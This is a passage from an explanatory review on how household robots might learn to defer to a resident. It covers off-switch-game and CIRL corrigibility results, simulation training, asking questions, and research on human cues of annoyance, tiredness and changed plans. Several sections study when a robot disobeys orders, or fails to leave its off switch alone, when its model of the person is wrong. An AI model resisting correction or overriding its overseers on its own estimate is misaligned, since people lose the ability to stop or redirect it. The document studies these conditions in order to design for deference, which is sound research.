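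$$\Delta = 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times (-3) - 0.2 = 0.34$$

This is the value of the cue to a robot that cannot ask.

Suppose instead that the resident sighs just as often overall, on 22% of evenings, but for reasons unrelated to the robot. Then $\Delta$ is $0.78 \times 0.2 - 0.2$, or about −0.04, and the robot does better by ignoring the sigh. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note more generally that if the person's choice is a random event unconnected with $U_a$, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. Similarly, a designer who made avatars slump at random, only to look lifelike, would be training the robot to disregard slumps.

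Uncertainty therefore gives a robot a reason to defer, but only if it treats the person's reactions as depending on what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) observe that the earlier work treated the robot's uncertainty in the abstract, whereas a real robot would have to learn what a person wants from that person's behaviour. A similar condition applies in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without having been told what it is. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), such a robot can respond to redirection without any dedicated code when the person's instructions reduce its uncertainty about what to value.

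In Milli and colleagues' model, the person gives an order at every step, and the robot either follows it or acts on its own estimate of what the person wants. People sometimes give poor orders, so a robot with a good estimate does better than one that always obeys. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about, a robot whose model of the person left out some of these features obeyed less than it should have. It could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

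A household robot that has learned from counts of tidied objects and collisions is missing features in this sense. Its model doesn't represent noise or wanting to be alone, so if the resident told it to stop, it could interpret the order only as a mistake. Milli and colleagues advise designers to give robots more complex models and to err on the side of obedience until those models are good. They also propose a check in which the robot follows every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and records how often its own estimate would have led it to the same action. Frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing. The check is sensible, but it depends on orders, so it can't reveal a missing feature when the resident only sighs and sits down.

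*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three other assumptions behind the off-switch result: the game happens only once, the person is rational, and asking for feedback carries no penalty. All three are doubtful in a home. In the example, the incentive to consult the resident is 0.6 when there is no penalty. A penalty of 0.3 per question halves the incentive, and a penalty of 0.6 removes it. Later work relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the robot estimates what the person wants from the person's signals, finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

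The resident may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that always deferring can then be a mistake, even when the person is perfectly rational. In one example, a person wants to delete files on a computer, and an assistant has code that may not suit it. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code fits. If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair earn 1 point on average. They earn 1.75 if it waits only with the newer type of code and runs the older type at once, because an error with the older type does little harm. Similarly, if a household robot sees spilled tea spreading towards the photographs while the resident faces the other way, it should move the photographs before asking. Usually, though, the situation is less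 urgent, and the resident knows whether the robot is welcome.

### Giving way in space

A robot can learn some behaviour that looks considerate without seeing a sigh or frown. Puig and colleagues' robot, for example, learned to back up for an avatar through a reward that depends on distance. When the robot is closer than one metre, it earns reward by moving away. Between one and two metres it earns 2 points at every step, and when it is further off it earns reward by moving closer. It also earns a bonus for facing the avatar.

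The results are modest. Puig and colleagues measured how often the trained robot backed up or almost stopped to avoid a nearby avatar. Its rate was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for a hand-written controller that had a map of the home. Even so, 51% of the trained robot's trials ended in a collision, about the same as for the controller.

In the task where robot and avatar put objects away together, a collision carried a 5-point penalty and ended the trial. Puig and colleagues removed the robot's four basic moves (step forwards, step backwards, turn left and turn right). With partners of the kind it had trained with, collisions rose from 12% of trials to 32%, although these figures varied a lot between runs. The success rate also rose, from 78% to 86%, because the robot no longer spent time making way. Giving way therefore meant finishing fewer tasks, but the robot had learned to do it because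 collisions reduced its reward more than unfinished tasks did. The same method could presumably teach a robot to stop for a tired person, if tiredness were visible in the simulator and affected the reward.

Without those additions, spatial yielding can even work against deference. If an annoyed resident goes to another room to be alone, the robot would earn its navigation reward by following them, keeping a polite distance but staying within two metres.

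The trial with 30 volunteers is another reason not to infer too much from a smooth encounter. Each volunteer did the tidying task ten times alone and ten times with each of two robots. They needed about 1,253 steps alone, about 937 with a robot that had trained with a single learned partner, and about 1,015 with one that had trained with three kinds of scripted partner. Both robots had often failed with the mixed set of automated partners, but they succeeded in every trial with the volunteers, who adapted to them.

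Puig and colleagues conclude that their automated partners do not accurately capture how people and robots interact, although the two robots ranked in the same order with the volunteers as with the automated partners. A perfect success rate is therefore hard to interpret for a designer interested in deference. It may mean that the robot fits in well with people, or that people are good at working around it. Working around a robot is easy for a rested volunteer at a keyboard, but an exhausted resident may not want to do it.

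Puig and colleagues suggest that robots might cope better with new partners if the training partners differed in traits such as speed as well as in which objects they move. Walking speed would be a useful place to start, because an avatar can show it without a face and a robot that tracks the avatar's position could already detect it.

### Asking

Asking is the best substitute in the worked example, where it takes the robot from 0.2 to 0.5 without any cue. A robot can also practise asking in simulation, because an avatar without a face can still answer questions.

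The robot in *PACT*, like the one in *COOPERA*, has to guess a simulated person's general intention and then the specific help they need. Before finalizing each guess, it may ask a question if it hasn't reached its question limit. One version is trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each question. It reached high accuracy while asking less often than a version that copied a few worked examples, which asked the most of all the versions.

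To compare the versions, the researchers divide accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{question rate}}$$

They chose this measure for its simplicity, and they acknowledge that it penalises every question equally. A question therefore counts the same whether the person is rested or exhausted. The measure also counts all mistakes alike. In the worked example, always continuing would be right 80% of the time without any questions, and would score 0.8. Asking only when the cue appears would be right 94% of the time with a question rate of 0.22, and would score 0.77. The measure would therefore rank the robot that never checks above the one that does, although the second receives almost three times as much reward. Counting mistakes alike is reasonable in an experiment about guessing which object somebody needs, where one mistake may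 be about as bad as another. But a robot trained to maximise this measure would learn to ask too little when an intrusion is much worse than a needless pause.

The flat charge matters because the people who least want the robot around may also be the people who least want its questions. Suppose a question costs a welcoming resident 0.1 points and an unwelcoming one 1.1. The average cost is still 0.3, and a robot that always asks still earns 0.5. But its best policy with the cue is now the reverse of what it was. It should withdraw when the cue appears and ask when it does not:

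$$0.72 - 0.72 \times 0.1 - 0.06 \times 1.1 = 0.582$$

Asking only when the cue appears would earn about 0.46, because most of the questions would go to people who resented them.

Asking also works only if people answer honestly, and many people will tell a robot, as they would a guest, that it's no trouble. If a resident who doesn't want the robot there says "carry on" half the time, always asking earns only 0.2, which is no better than never asking, and the cue is again worth 0.34.

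### Overt acts and cautious defaults

A resident who has changed plans may take a photograph out of the robot's gripper, close a door or stand in front of the table. Overt acts like these are easier to simulate than a sigh because they change the position of an object or a body, which current simulators already track. Puig and colleagues' robot learned to go for the second object when it found that the avatar was picking up the first, and in *HARP-Bench* the person may take something the robot needs.

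These acts happen late, but they are hard to misread. Suppose the resident always steps in when the robot is unwelcome, but only after it has done a third of the damage. A robot that continues until then would earn an average of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1)$, or 0.6, which is more than it could earn from the sigh. If the resident steps in only half the time and otherwise puts up with the robot, the average falls to 0.4. A resident who wants the photographs will probably get up to save them, but this method fails anyone who is too tired to get up.

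A designer can also limit the harm from misjudging the resident by giving the robot cautious defaults. The robot might vacuum only when nobody is home, work quietly when somebody is, and leave alone anything that would be hard to put back. If quiet work earned 0.8 points when welcome and lost only 1 when unwelcome, the robot would average 0.44 without a cue or a question, compared with 0.2 for working as usual. Such rules are easy to add, and a robot should probably have them whatever else it learns. But a robot that follows them acts the same whether the resident is having a good evening or a bad one, so it isn't deferring to the resident. Stopping whenever anybody walks in would be too cautious, since the robot would earn nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with too little confidence in its judgement of what is useful will be ineffective.

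*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the usual single reward into five parts, with deference and low impact separate from the reward for the task. Fixed gaps between their weights keep the task reward from outweighing the safety terms. A household robot built this way could not disregard the resident's wishes in order to get more tidying done. It would still need some evidence of those wishes, because a priority on deference has no effect when the robot can't tell that anybody wants it to stop.

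### Models that have met human expressions before

Vision-language models are the most serious challenge to the claim that a simulator must show the cues. They learn from huge collections of images and text by and about people, so they may connect a slumped posture with tiredness before anyone puts them in a robot. Step 3 of the argument allows for this, since pretraining is another possible source of the response.

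Recognising a sigh and acting on it are separate problems, however. A model may correctly describe the resident as exhausted while the robot goes on vacuuming, because nothing connects the description to what the robot does. The robot also needs a way to decide that an exhausted person would prefer quiet, and that this matters more than a clean floor.

*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers both parts. For five days, a hidden operator drove a wheeled rubbish bin around a university café, approaching people whether or not they seemed to want it, and sometimes from behind. The researchers then ran their system on recordings of these encounters. A simple detector picked out moments when somebody turned their head, or when the robot came within 1.2 metres of someone who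 had not. At those moments, a vision-language model described the person's behaviour and estimated whether they wanted to interact. Given a further prompt, the model then chose between approaching, leaving and "probing", which meant carrying on as before to gather more evidence.

For the moments that began with a head turn, the descriptions were right 60% of the time and the choice of action was right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the method. The action could be right even when the description was wrong, because small errors often didn't matter. When Bu and colleagues had the model analyse a clip five times, the accounts might differ on a brief glance but still all include that the person wanted to be left alone. The researchers also noticed that people repeated and strengthened their signals when the robot missed them, which gave it a second chance.

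None of this came from avatars, so the study is good evidence that a robot can get the ability to respond to human cues from other sources. It is weaker evidence that the responses work, because the robot never acted on the model's choices in front of a person, and those choices were judged by an expert who had helped to label the recordings. Probing also does little harm in a café, where the robot will soon roll past, whereas in the evening scene carrying on as before means more vacuuming.

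The system would probably miss the resident in the chair, because someone who sighs three metres away without moving their head would not trigger the detector. The café robot recorded sound, but the system used only images. *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* (2025) points out that a robot also needs to process images at a high frame rate to catch short cues. The robot must then work out whether a cue was aimed at it, since a resident may be frowning at a telephone. *HRIBench* (2025) includes this distinction in its tests and reports that two leading models of the time still made basic visual mistakes.

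Training in simulation could also undo some of the benefit. The robot in *PACT* interprets what it sees with a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, so it probably starts out knowing something about how tired people look. But it learns when to ask from days spent with simulated people whose faces and posture show no sign of their mood. The knowledge may survive this training but never affect a decision. If the avatars' expressions or postures varied at random, the robot would have a reason to ignore that knowledge.

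A designer could avoid this by keeping the vision-language model separate from the policy that learned in simulation. The policy would handle moving and tidying, and the model could interrupt it. Someone would then have to decide how certain the model's output must be to trigger an interruption. In the worked example, the robot should ask when the chance that it is unwelcome passes 10% and stop when it passes 70%, so it needs a reliable estimate of that chance. Bu and colleagues caution that they have not shown their model's outputs to be reliable as probabilities. When the output seemed too uncertain, their system probed, and the expert considered that the right choice in fewer than half of those cases.

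## What do people show when they are annoyed, tired or changing their plans?

The living-room calculation used a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 for the sigh. Such figures are rarely available for real cues. Researchers often count how many people smile, look round or go quiet after a robot makes a mistake, which is roughly a hit rate if the mistake annoyed them. They less often count how many do the same when nothing is wrong, so false-alarm rates are harder to find.

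### Annoyance

Studies differ in how often people react when a robot they are using makes a mistake. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, people reacted to 97.67% of the errors, which would fit 42 out of 43. In the two experiments of *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), all but two of the 28 participants reacted visibly. In other experiments, people reacted in only about half of the situations where something went wrong.

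Strong reactions seem to be rare among passers-by. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025) reports 427 encounters in which a robot and a pedestrian or cyclist were in each other's way. Observers noted only 34 very strong expressions (8%), some of which may have had nothing to do with the robot. Faces were also hard to judge. Two observers who coded the same 20 encounters agreed about the person's expression in nine and about whether the person changed course in 19. The resident in the chair is probably somewhere between passers-by and people who work with a robot, since they aren't working with it but can't walk past it either.

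Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, give the most detailed account of what people do when a robot goes wrong. They coded 578 situations in which a robot broke down or behaved oddly while serving drinks, assembling toys, asking for directions or learning a task. People moved their heads most often, 1,279 times, mainly to look at the robot, the experimenter, a companion or an object. They made only 248 hand gestures, few of them pointing or waving. Some people stood still when the trouble began, which could easily be mistaken for calm.

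Giuliani and colleagues counted 314 smiles but only 124 grimaces. They suspect that many of the smiles came from frustration, although they didn't ask people how they felt. They cite an experiment in which 90% of participants smiled while filling in a web form designed to frustrate them.

In *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction*, Weidemann and Rußwinkel (2021) had 30 participants hand coloured balls to two robots, one after the other. The robots fumbled the handover in nine of 11 rounds for one group and in two for the other. The first group rated their frustration about 32 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also laughed more, and in the first session they smiled more.

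Weidemann and Rußwinkel recorded only whether each reaction occurred at all during a session, which weakens this comparison. If everybody had a 20% chance of smiling in any round with a fumble, 36% of people would smile at least once in two such rounds and 87% in nine, even if frustration had no effect on smiling. The result is still a good reason not to treat a smile as permission to carry on.

In the second session of the same experiment, people who reported more frustration were more likely to breathe out audibly or visibly, pull their eyebrows together and shake their heads, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.50. In the first session, however, frustration went with eye-rolling and mouth-twisting. With 30 people and many possible reactions, some correlations of this size will occur by chance. A sigh is a plausible sign of annoyance, but no study here comes close to establishing a hit rate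 as firm as 0.7.

People also show more when somebody can see them. Giuliani and colleagues counted 0.22 laughs per situation when the experimenter was visible and 0.01 when the experimenter was hidden. People in groups smiled about twice as often as people alone. One man smiled and laughed while a robot bartender kept asking his companion for an order. He stopped as soon as the experimenter explained that the system had a fault, although the robot kept asking. Part of the difference in laughter probably comes from the tasks, because the experimenter was hidden mainly in the toy-assembly study. But a resident alone with a robot may well be less expressive than a volunteer in a laboratory.

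#### How soon it appears

People react quickly when a robot makes a sudden mistake. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, they reacted on average 0.33 seconds after an unpredictable error became noticeable. When the robot's movement gave the error away in advance, the average reaction came 0.03 seconds before that point, although individual reactions varied by a couple of seconds either way. Annoyance at a vacuum cleaner has no such starting point and may build up over ten minutes, so these timings are little help in predicting when it would begin to show.

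If the robot misses the first reaction, it may get a clearer one. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, people typically began with implicit signals and moved on to explicit ones, and for 58% of errors they volunteered information about what had gone wrong. When an unnoticed error caused further problems, people reacted again to 64% of them. But *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), in which a person played the robot, found that some people's reactions did not grow stronger. Some people go quiet instead, and *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review, lists silence among the signs that a spoken exchange with a robot has failed.

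#### Sending a robot away

Some cues are deliberate. *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of somebody in conversation waving off a floor-cleaning robot, but the study used a simulated robot waiter. Each of the 24 participants wore an augmented-reality headset and chatted with two actors playing potential employers while the waiter made mistakes and interrupted. The participants had to communicate 13 different intentions to the waiter while keeping up with the conversation.

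Across 624 responses, people used their eyes in 95%, a gesture in 85% and speech in 34%. They used facial expressions in four responses, or 0.64%. Some said that making faces at a waiter seemed socially inappropriate, and others said that facial expressions would be hard for a robot to detect.

When the robot hovered nearby and disturbed the conversation, 48% of responses combined a look at the robot with a dismissive wave. Lyu and colleagues measure how far people agree on a signal with

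$$AR = \frac{|P|}{|P|-1}\sum_i\left(\frac{|P_i|}{|P|}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{|P|-1}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of responses and $|P_i|$ is the number in each group of identical ones. The result is the chance that two responses picked at random are the same. For dismissing the robot it was 0.23, the highest of the 13 intentions. For interrupting the robot while it was talking, it was 0.02. Even the most standard way of sending a robot off is therefore far from universal, and in 4% of cases people did nothing at all.

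Lyu and colleagues asked people to signal to the robot and to assume that it could understand anything. The results therefore show how people signal deliberately, but a resident who sighs and turns away may not mean to signal anything. The study also found that people adapt their gestures to the robot's build. With a dog-like robot, 31% of responses included a gesture below table height, compared with 3% for a humanoid.

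#### Being watched

In *Assessment of Distraction and the Impact on Technology Acceptance*, Maggi, Raggioli and colleagues studied a milder intrusion that is closer to home life. Eighteen adults aged 53 to 82 each watched television, made coffee, talked on the phone and read news on a laptop in a furnished room with Pepper, a humanoid robot. During each activity, the robot wandered around and stopped twice to look at the person for ten seconds, first from 2.5 metres away and then from 1.5.

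| Activity | Mental load, as the researchers ranked it | Looks at the robot | Smiles at the robot | Changes of posture | Distraction, self-rated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Low | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| Making coffee | Medium | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Talking on the phone | Medium to high | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Working at the laptop | High | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.8 |

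People looked at the robot about nine times as often while watching television as while making coffee. Mental load explains only part of this difference. People looked at the robot less while making coffee than while talking on the phone, even though making coffee took less concentration, because they stood with their backs to it. A robot that treated glances as signs of annoyance would wrongly conclude that it bothers people most when they are sitting facing the room with little to do.

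Participants almost never smiled or changed posture throughout the study. They also reported little distraction, so the study doesn't show how they would behave if the robot really annoyed them. Smiling was not significantly related to participants' own ratings of distraction, but those who smiled more seemed more distracted to a clinician. A clinician also counted the smiles from the recordings, so the smiles may have influenced that judgement.

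Zhou's 32 interviews also suggest that pedestrians who felt strongly that the robot should change its behaviour often let it pass very close and watched it for most of the approach. Their closeness is counterintuitive, but someone who thinks the robot ought to move has a reason not to give way. Zhou presents this cue as a direction for further work.

### Tiredness

Tiredness lasts for hours, and experimenters can't produce it with a single brief event such as a dropped ball. They usually keep people awake instead, which makes participants far more tired than most people are after a day at work.

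Sundelin, Lekander and colleagues (2013), in *Cues of Fatigue*, photographed ten people after normal sleep and again after 31 hours awake. Forty observers rated the sleep-deprived faces as having more drooping eyelids, redder and more swollen eyes, paler skin and more downturned mouths. These differences were small, between 3 and 15 millimetres on a 100-millimetre rating line. The observers also rated the tired faces as sadder, even though they were looking carefully at still photographs, so a robot across the room is unlikely to be able to tell tiredness from sadness.

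Eyelid closure is the best-developed measure of tiredness, thanks to research on drowsy drivers. The usual version, PERCLOS, is the proportion of time, typically over a minute or more, during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Ordinary blinks are too brief to add much to it, but slow closures raise it. However, PERCLOS detects sleepiness, and someone can be exhausted after a day of lifting or arguing without being about to fall asleep. The eyelids also lower when a person reads a phone in their lap.

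Yawning is easier to see, since a yawn lasts around six seconds and opens the whole mouth. People yawn most often just before sleep and just after waking, but they also yawn when they see somebody else yawn or when they are bored. Provine and Hamernik (1986), in *Yawning*, found that students yawned more while watching a television test pattern than while watching music videos. An evening yawn is decent evidence of tiredness, but not yawning means little, because a tired person may go an hour without doing it.

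Most people would think first of a slump and a slow walk as signs of tiredness, but these also have the most competing explanations. Sleep loss reliably slows people's responses in laboratory tests, but its effect on how they cross a room is less clear. Low mood looks similar. *Embodiment of Sadness and Depression* (Michalak, Troje and colleagues, 2009) found that depressed patients walked more slowly than other people, swung their arms less and slumped more. Pain and age also slow people down, and almost anyone slumps in a soft armchair.

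### A change of plan

People usually look at an object before they use it. *The Roles of Vision and Eye Movements in the Control of Activities of Daily Living* (Land, Mennie and Rusted, 1999) describes the eye movements of three people making tea. When the next object was out of reach, the person began to turn their body roughly a second before handling it and looked at it about half a second before.

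Other actions have different lead times. When people walk round a corner, the head turns in the new direction about 0.2 seconds before the body's path changes, according to Grasso, Glasauer and colleagues (1996) in *The Predictive Brain*. In *Using Gaze Patterns to Predict Task Intent in Collaboration*, Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015) used customers' gaze to predict which sandwich ingredient they would ask for. The predictions were correct 76% of the time and came, on average, about 1.8 seconds before the customer named the ingredient.

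Half a second of warning is enough for a robot to stop its arm when the resident reaches for the same photograph, but it doesn't help if the robot put that photograph in a drawer two minutes ago. These lead times also apply to the next movement, and a plan can change long before the resident acts on it. The resident may decide on the stairs to sort the photographs but sit down for ten minutes before starting, and their eyes and body may show no sign of the plan during that time.

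A look at the table is also weak evidence on its own. Some of Lyu and colleagues' participants said the robot's movements drew their eyes even when they did not mean to signal anything, and others kept watching to make sure it did nothing unexpected. A robot clearing photographs will attract glances towards them. A look is more informative if it continues after the robot has moved away, or if the person's body turns the same way.

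People often act without signalling first. When Lyu and colleagues' robot was about to spill a drink, participants most often looked at the drink and took hold of it, and over half of their own accounts mentioned only holding the glass. Agreement on these self-reported cues was 0.30, higher than for any other intention, and taking hold of something is the closest these studies come to a shared sign for "leave this to me".

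### Whether this is a good moment

A robot could try to judge only whether a person is open to an interruption, without identifying the person's state, as the robot in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* did. It estimated interruptibility from the direction of the person's face (at the robot, to the side or down), the angles of their joints, and nearby objects such as a book, cup, laptop or phone. It approached after 2.5 seconds in which every estimate was favourable.

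Participants assembled wooden structures, with breaks in between. While they were building, the robot waited an average of 46 seconds before approaching, compared with 17 seconds for a robot that timed its approach at random. When a human operator decided, the wait was 176 seconds. During breaks the order reversed, and the operators sent the robot in after about three seconds.

The two operators had the same instructions but chose different moments to send the robot in. One never interrupted anybody who was building. The other liked to send the robot in just as a person was finishing, and sometimes interrupted them before they were done. Better cues would not have settled this, because the operators disagreed about what was considerate.

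A bigger problem for the evening scene is that the experiment counted people as interruptible whenever they were on a break, and 64% of them spent their breaks on a couch. By that standard, a resident who has just dropped into a chair with nothing in their hands is an ideal person to approach. Idleness is a sensible sign of availability in a workshop, where the alternative is work, but people at home are often idle because they want to be left alone.

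### The dispute over faces

Whether a robot should look for annoyance in faces depends partly on a long-running debate in psychology. The basic-emotion view, which Paul Ekman did most to develop, holds that a few emotions (usually anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere share. Ekman allowed for exceptions through display rules, the social conventions about when to hide, exaggerate or mask a feeling.

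In their review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues agree that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but they give three reasons against reading emotions from faces. People in the same emotional state often make different faces, so expressions are unreliable signs of emotion. Expressions also aren't specific to one state, since people may scowl when they are angry, concentrating or hearing a bad joke. Finally, results from one culture or situation may not hold in another.

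These objections correspond closely to hit rates and false-alarm rates. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. If the hit rate in the living-room example were 0.3 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1, the scowl would still help a robot that cannot ask a little, raising its average from 0.2 to 0.3, but a robot that can ask would gain nothing, since it needs a hit rate above 0.6 to benefit.

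In their reply, *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue that both sides had concentrated too much on six emotions and six posed faces. They say people express many more states, often in blends, and use voice, posture and gaze as well as the face. If they are right, the standard scowl has a poor record because it is too narrow a target, and expression as a whole carries more information.

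*Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in similar contexts, such as weddings or sporting events, in every region studied. This is strong evidence that facial expressions aren't random. But the videos don't record what anybody felt, and the software had learned its categories from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India.

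For a household robot, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Neither claims that a single image of a scowl shows that a person is angry at the robot. If Cowen and colleagues are right, the robot should combine the face with other channels, and if Barrett and colleagues are right, it should also take into account the situation and the person. The smiles in the robot studies fit both accounts, because they are misleading on their own but make sense once the observer knows that the robot has just made a mistake.

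### Differences between people

Many people learn display rules against showing annoyance to a guest or a servant. In the best-known experiment on display rules, Ekman and Wallace Friesen showed unpleasant films to Japanese and American students. Both groups made similar faces when alone, but the Japanese students more often covered their disgust with a smile when an experimenter was present. Critics have questioned whether display rules explain the difference, and the result shouldn't be generalized to everyone in the two countries. Giuliani and colleagues found that participants in Germany and Austria also smiled more when an experimenter was in view.

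None of the robot studies compares cultures directly. Their participants were mainly in Germany, Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and used different robots for different tasks, so the results can't show whether annoyed people behave differently in Italy than in Germany.

People differ a great deal within a culture. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* cites earlier work with a robot that unpacked groceries, in which no two participants reacted to the same error in the same way. Personality may explain some of this variation. Maggi and colleagues found that more agreeable people smiled at the robot more (a correlation of 0.51), though they tested many such relationships in only 18 people. If the finding holds, it will be hardest to tell how the most polite residents feel about an intrusion.

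Autistic people may be misread even more often. *Facial Expression Production in Autism* (Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham, 2018) combined the results of earlier studies and found that, on average, autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time. Their expressions were no less intense, but observers judged them to be less accurate. Some of the difficulty may therefore be that observers expect a different style of expression. Many autistic people also avoid eye contact for reasons unrelated to the person or robot in front of them, so a robot that interprets an averted gaze as rejection would keep withdrawing from someone who wanted its help.

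Parkinson's disease often reduces movement in the face, a symptom called hypomimia or facial masking, and people mistake the still face for boredom or unhappiness. The disease can also slow a person's walk and bend their posture. Someone with Parkinson's may therefore look tired to a robot every evening, however they feel, and may not look annoyed even when they are. People with such conditions are also among those who could benefit most from a robot at home.

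### Context and baseline

A few numbers show how much this matters. In the living-room example, the cue raised the chance that the robot was unwelcome from 20% to 64%. Suppose that the cue is a slump, and that illness makes the resident slump on 60% of the evenings when the robot is welcome, instead of 10%. The chance after a slump is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.14}{0.62} \approx 0.23$$

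and the robot has learned almost nothing. Without the slump the chance would be about 16%. Both figures fall in the range where the robot should ask, so the cue would never change what it does.

Comparing people with themselves can recover some of the information. If $x$ is this evening's measurement, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the person's usual average and spread, the robot can use

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

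Suppose one resident normally walks at 0.8 metres per second with a spread of 0.05, and another at 1.2 with a spread of 0.15. If they walk at 0.7 and 1.05 tonight, the second has slowed down by more but is only one spread below normal, while the first is two spreads below. The robot still has to find out why the first resident is slow.

The behaviours differ in what else the robot needs to know before it can use them.

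| Behaviour | Some things that produce it | What the robot would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sigh | Annoyance, tiredness, relief | What has just happened, and how often this person sighs |
| Smile | Pleasure, frustration, politeness | Whether something has just gone wrong, and who is watching |
| Look at the robot | Annoyance, curiosity, having little else to do | What the person is doing and which way they are facing |
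| Slump or slow walk | Tiredness, low mood, illness, a soft chair | The person's usual posture and pace |
| Lowered eyelids | Sleepiness, looking down | Where the head is pointing, and how long the lids stay down |
| Look or turn towards an object | An intended reach, the robot's own movement nearby | What the robot is doing there, and whether the body follows |
| Dismissive wave | Sending the robot away, saying no to somebody else | Whom the wave is for |
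| Taking hold of an object | Wanting to use it, keep it or protect it | Little, if the robot only needs to leave the object alone |

A baseline can also hide the annoyance the robot is meant to detect. If a robot vacuum has annoyed the resident every evening since it arrived, it will have recorded stiff shoulders and short answers as normal. It would need measurements from times when it was switched off or in another room, which is when it is least able to observe the resident.

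## How well can robots read these signals in real people?

Robots read people's reactions fairly well when they have just done something that might be wrong and can ask about it. They do much worse when they must watch someone continuously or when the person reacts only mildly. A robot watching the resident in the armchair faces both problems.

Most of the studies are about robot errors, and there is little on tiredness or changes of plan. Errors are convenient to study because experimenters can schedule them and so know when to look for a reaction.

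### When the robot can ask

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that uses people's faces and speech to detect a robot arm's mistakes. Two fixed cameras keep the person's face in view, and software measures action units, which are coded movements of facial muscles, such as lowering the brows. A model estimates at each moment whether a facial change could be a reaction to an error. If it detects possible reactions in more than half of a four-second window, the system flags a possible mistake. A language model also checks the person's speech for remarks like "drop it" that may be reactions to a mistake.

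If the robot has been still for more than three seconds, it ignores the reaction. Otherwise it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" When the person answers that nothing is wrong, the system becomes less sensitive to their facial expressions for a while.

Fourteen people used this system, and another 14 used a robot that waited for them to report its errors. Both groups assembled a bench from pipes and told the robot how to pack two boxes. The researchers programmed the robot to make two errors in each task. During assembly, the system detected errors after an average of 9.0 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the robot that waited. During packing, the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds.

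The system caught every error that participants noticed, but they could also report errors aloud, so this doesn't measure how well it read their faces. The robot that waited also caught every error during assembly, and 92% during packing. Faces alone triggered about 23% of the new system's detections in assembly and 46% in packing. The time saved is also a little misleading, because timing stopped when the system first flagged a possible error, before it asked the person.

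The questions seem to have had another benefit, since people reported errors sooner to the robot that asked them. One participant, who felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake, was relieved when it noticed by itself. Stiber and colleagues write that people liked the questions even when they were false alarms, but don't say how many false alarms there were. Each session lasted about 50 minutes, and a resident who heard such questions every evening might like them less.

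Checking the robot's own movements would work poorly in the evening scene. A vacuum cleaner is nearly always moving, so it would wrongly treat a sigh about a telephone call as a reaction to itself. A robot standing still in the resident's way would ignore every sigh, even one about the robot.

### Reactions that don't show

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had much less success with conversation. Forty people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a humanlike head. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each exchange, the person pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The study produced about 2,600 video clips, and participants had reported a mistake in 27% of them.

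The detector picked out the three moments in each clip with the most facial movement and classified them. Janssens and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen clip with a mistake higher than a randomly chosen clip without one. The best version scored 0.48, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

To check whether the method was at fault, they tried it on 139 short internet clips of people who looked either clearly confused or neutral. The AUC rose to 0.78. That figure is approximate because the test set had only about 28 clips, but the method seems to work when expressions are strong.

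Human raters also struggled with the robot conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 of the clips without sound and were right 56% of the time. Always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time. The raters agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. On average, they recognised half of the mistakes and wrongly saw one in 41% of the clips without mistakes. In the living-room example, a cue with those rates would raise the chance that the robot is unwelcome from 20% to only 23%.

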